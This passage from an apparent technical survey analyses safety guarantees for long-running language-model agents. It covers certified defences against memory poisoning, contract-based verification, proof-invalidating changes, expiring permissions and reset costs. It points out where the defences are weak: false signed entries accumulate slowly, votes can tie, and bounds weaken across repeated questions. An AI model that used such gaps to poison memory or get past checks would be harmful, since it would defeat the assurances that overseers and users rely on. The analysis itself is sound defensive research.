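The second defence limits the influence of false entries that have valid signatures. The system retrieves the 20 entries most relevant to a question. It then has the model answer the question five times, each time from five of those entries drawn at random, and a judge labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither". If one of the 20 entries is false, each draw has a 25% chance of including it, and the chance that at least three of the five draws include it is 10.4%. The probability of a malicious majority is therefore at most 10.4%, even if every draw that includes the false entry produces a malicious answer. With two false entries the bound is 40.2%, and with three it is 68.4%.

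The bound of 10.4% also depends on how the system counts votes. Sharma's proof assumes that an attack needs a majority of malicious answers to succeed, but the printed algorithm returns the most common label. With five answers, two malicious ones can tie with two correct ones, so the bound holds only if ties never go to the malicious answer. With seven, three malicious answers can win outright if the other four split evenly between two other labels. The judge also has to recognise a malicious answer. Each test scenario specified the right answer and the attacker's answer in advance, but a company usually won't have these when an employee asks a real question.

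In tests with 20 genuine entries and one false one, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Another defence, which has no certificate, allowed 3.8%, so a certified bound doesn't necessarily mean better protection in practice. SMSR's second defence also makes ten model calls per question instead of one, and together the two defences lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

The certificate's main limitation for a long-running agent is that it covers one question and assumes a fixed maximum number of false entries. If one false entry stays in the store and employees ask 20 questions about the same subject, the bound allows up to an 89% chance of at least one malicious answer. The number of false entries can also grow. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write, but a daily limit restricts only the rate, so an attacker can still add one entry a month. If the checkpoint condition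 were "at most one false entry", it would satisfy the first half of the joining rule for a limited number of questions, but nothing in SMSR ensures the second half.

Other systems offer narrower guarantees or none. *MutMem* (2026) signs and links every change to an agent's memory, which makes tampering detectable. It labels suspicious entries instead of deleting them. In *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), "verifiers" score the agent's memory decisions during training but are removed before the agent is used, so despite the paper's title, they certify nothing about a running agent.

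### Contracts between stretches

The stretches of a run can differ. An engineer can give each one a contract with a condition it assumes at the start and a condition it guarantees at the end. The stretches join safely if each guarantee implies the next stretch's assumption.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a simulated race car, treating straights, left turns and right turns as separate segments. If the car perceives its surroundings perfectly, it finishes each segment in a state allowed at the start of any next segment, so it can safely drive any sequence of them. The proof doesn't need a map of the track. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) similarly combines neural controllers to complete tasks with several stages.

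Perception systems make mistakes, so Watson and colleagues add a limit on the probability of error to each contract. These risks add up over a run, as per-step risks do. A million steps divided into stretches of 150 make 6,667 stretches, so to keep the total risk at 1%, each stretch can have a risk of at most about 1.5 in a million.

The error rates come from recorded sensor data, so they apply only in similar conditions. In another example from Watson and colleagues, a network estimated an aircraft's heading on a taxiway correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They model the two conditions separately because an average rate would be inaccurate for both.

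Dantas and colleagues call this kind of composition promising for language-model agents, but report that nobody has demonstrated it at scale. A language-model agent often decides its next task as it works, so an engineer may not know in advance which contracts to compose.

### Changes that end an assurance early

A proof applies only while the system matches the model that the verifier checked. Different changes affect different parts of it:

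- New model weights invalidate any proof that relies on the agent's decisions. They don't affect a proof about a gate that allows for every possible agent.
- A new tool can invalidate both, because it may give the agent a way around the gate.
- A new system prompt changes the context at the start of each stretch, so the restarted agent may no longer be in S.
- Wider permissions add actions that the proof never considered.

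After any of these changes, the engineer has to check both halves of the joining rule again. The new S also has to include any memory the old version left behind, because an inherited history can change how an agent behaves, as it did in the goal-drift experiments.

Software can detect some changes by storing a fingerprint of the weights, tools, prompt and permissions with the proof and comparing it with the current one at every checkpoint. This doesn't help if a provider updates a hosted model without changing its name. It also doesn't detect a change in the environment, such as a test network that turns out to be connected to the internet.

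### Permission that expires

An engineer who can prove only the first half of the joining rule can replace the second half with a test. Software lets the agent run for H steps, then checks whether the state is in S. If it is, the software lets the agent run for another H steps. Otherwise, the software stops the agent.

The system then never reaches a bad state, because the agent acts only during stretches that started in S. For version A, the software would check that the rule is first in the context, that the context has at most 51 entries, and that no file is missing, and then allow 150 more steps. If the agent never restarts, it fails this check after its first 150 steps and stops, which is safe but not very useful.

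This arrangement needs a safe way to stop and a condition that software can test reliably. A program can count the lines in a notes file, but it can't reliably tell whether any of them is misleading. If a person or another model decides that, the guarantee is only as reliable as their judgement.

Permissions can also expire after a fixed time. Sharma recommends replacing SMSR's secret key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates every entry signed with the old key. This limits how long a false entry can survive and how many can accumulate, but it also discards genuine entries.

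A note with a time limit can become false before it expires if the world changes. In a simulation with 5,000 configurations, Ren and Zhang found that notes with a fixed lifetime led to correct answers 94.7% of the time, compared with 99.97% for notes that the system checked before each use. The checks increased the average cost from 5.7 to 8.0 units, while working out every answer from scratch cost 11.6.

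### What resets cost

The simplest way to satisfy a checkpoint condition is to erase everything, but this also erases what the agent has learned. Ren and Zhang measured the cost on 700 tasks that an agent repeated over several sessions. The cost per success combines model calls, tool calls and text processed, and all figures come from the last three of six sessions:

| Agent | Success, stable environment | Cost per success | Success after a silent change | Cost per success |
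|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 207 | 68.9% | 219 |
| Ordinary notes | 83.4% | 83 | 18.4% | 379 |
| Checked notes | 80.7% | 87 | 70.6% | 163 |

In a stable environment, erasing the notes meant that each success took about 2.5 times as many resources. When the environment changed without notice, ordinary notes were far worse than none. Checked notes kept most of the benefit in the stable environment and avoided most of the harm after the change.

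The checks in this experiment relied on lookups that the researchers had designed for each type of task. On 87 tasks of unfamiliar types, a language model had to write the checks. After a silent change, the agent succeeded 55.9% of the time, almost the same as the 55.2% without memory, but each success cost 23% less.

Resets can reduce an agent's performance much less when it saves its work as it goes. Salle and colleagues varied how often agents compacted their context during long research and programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well at every setting, but the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the most frequent compaction.

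Salle and colleagues say the losses were small mainly because the agents' files contained most of what the agents needed to continue. Those files survive the reset, so a proof about the next stretch has to cover whatever they may contain.
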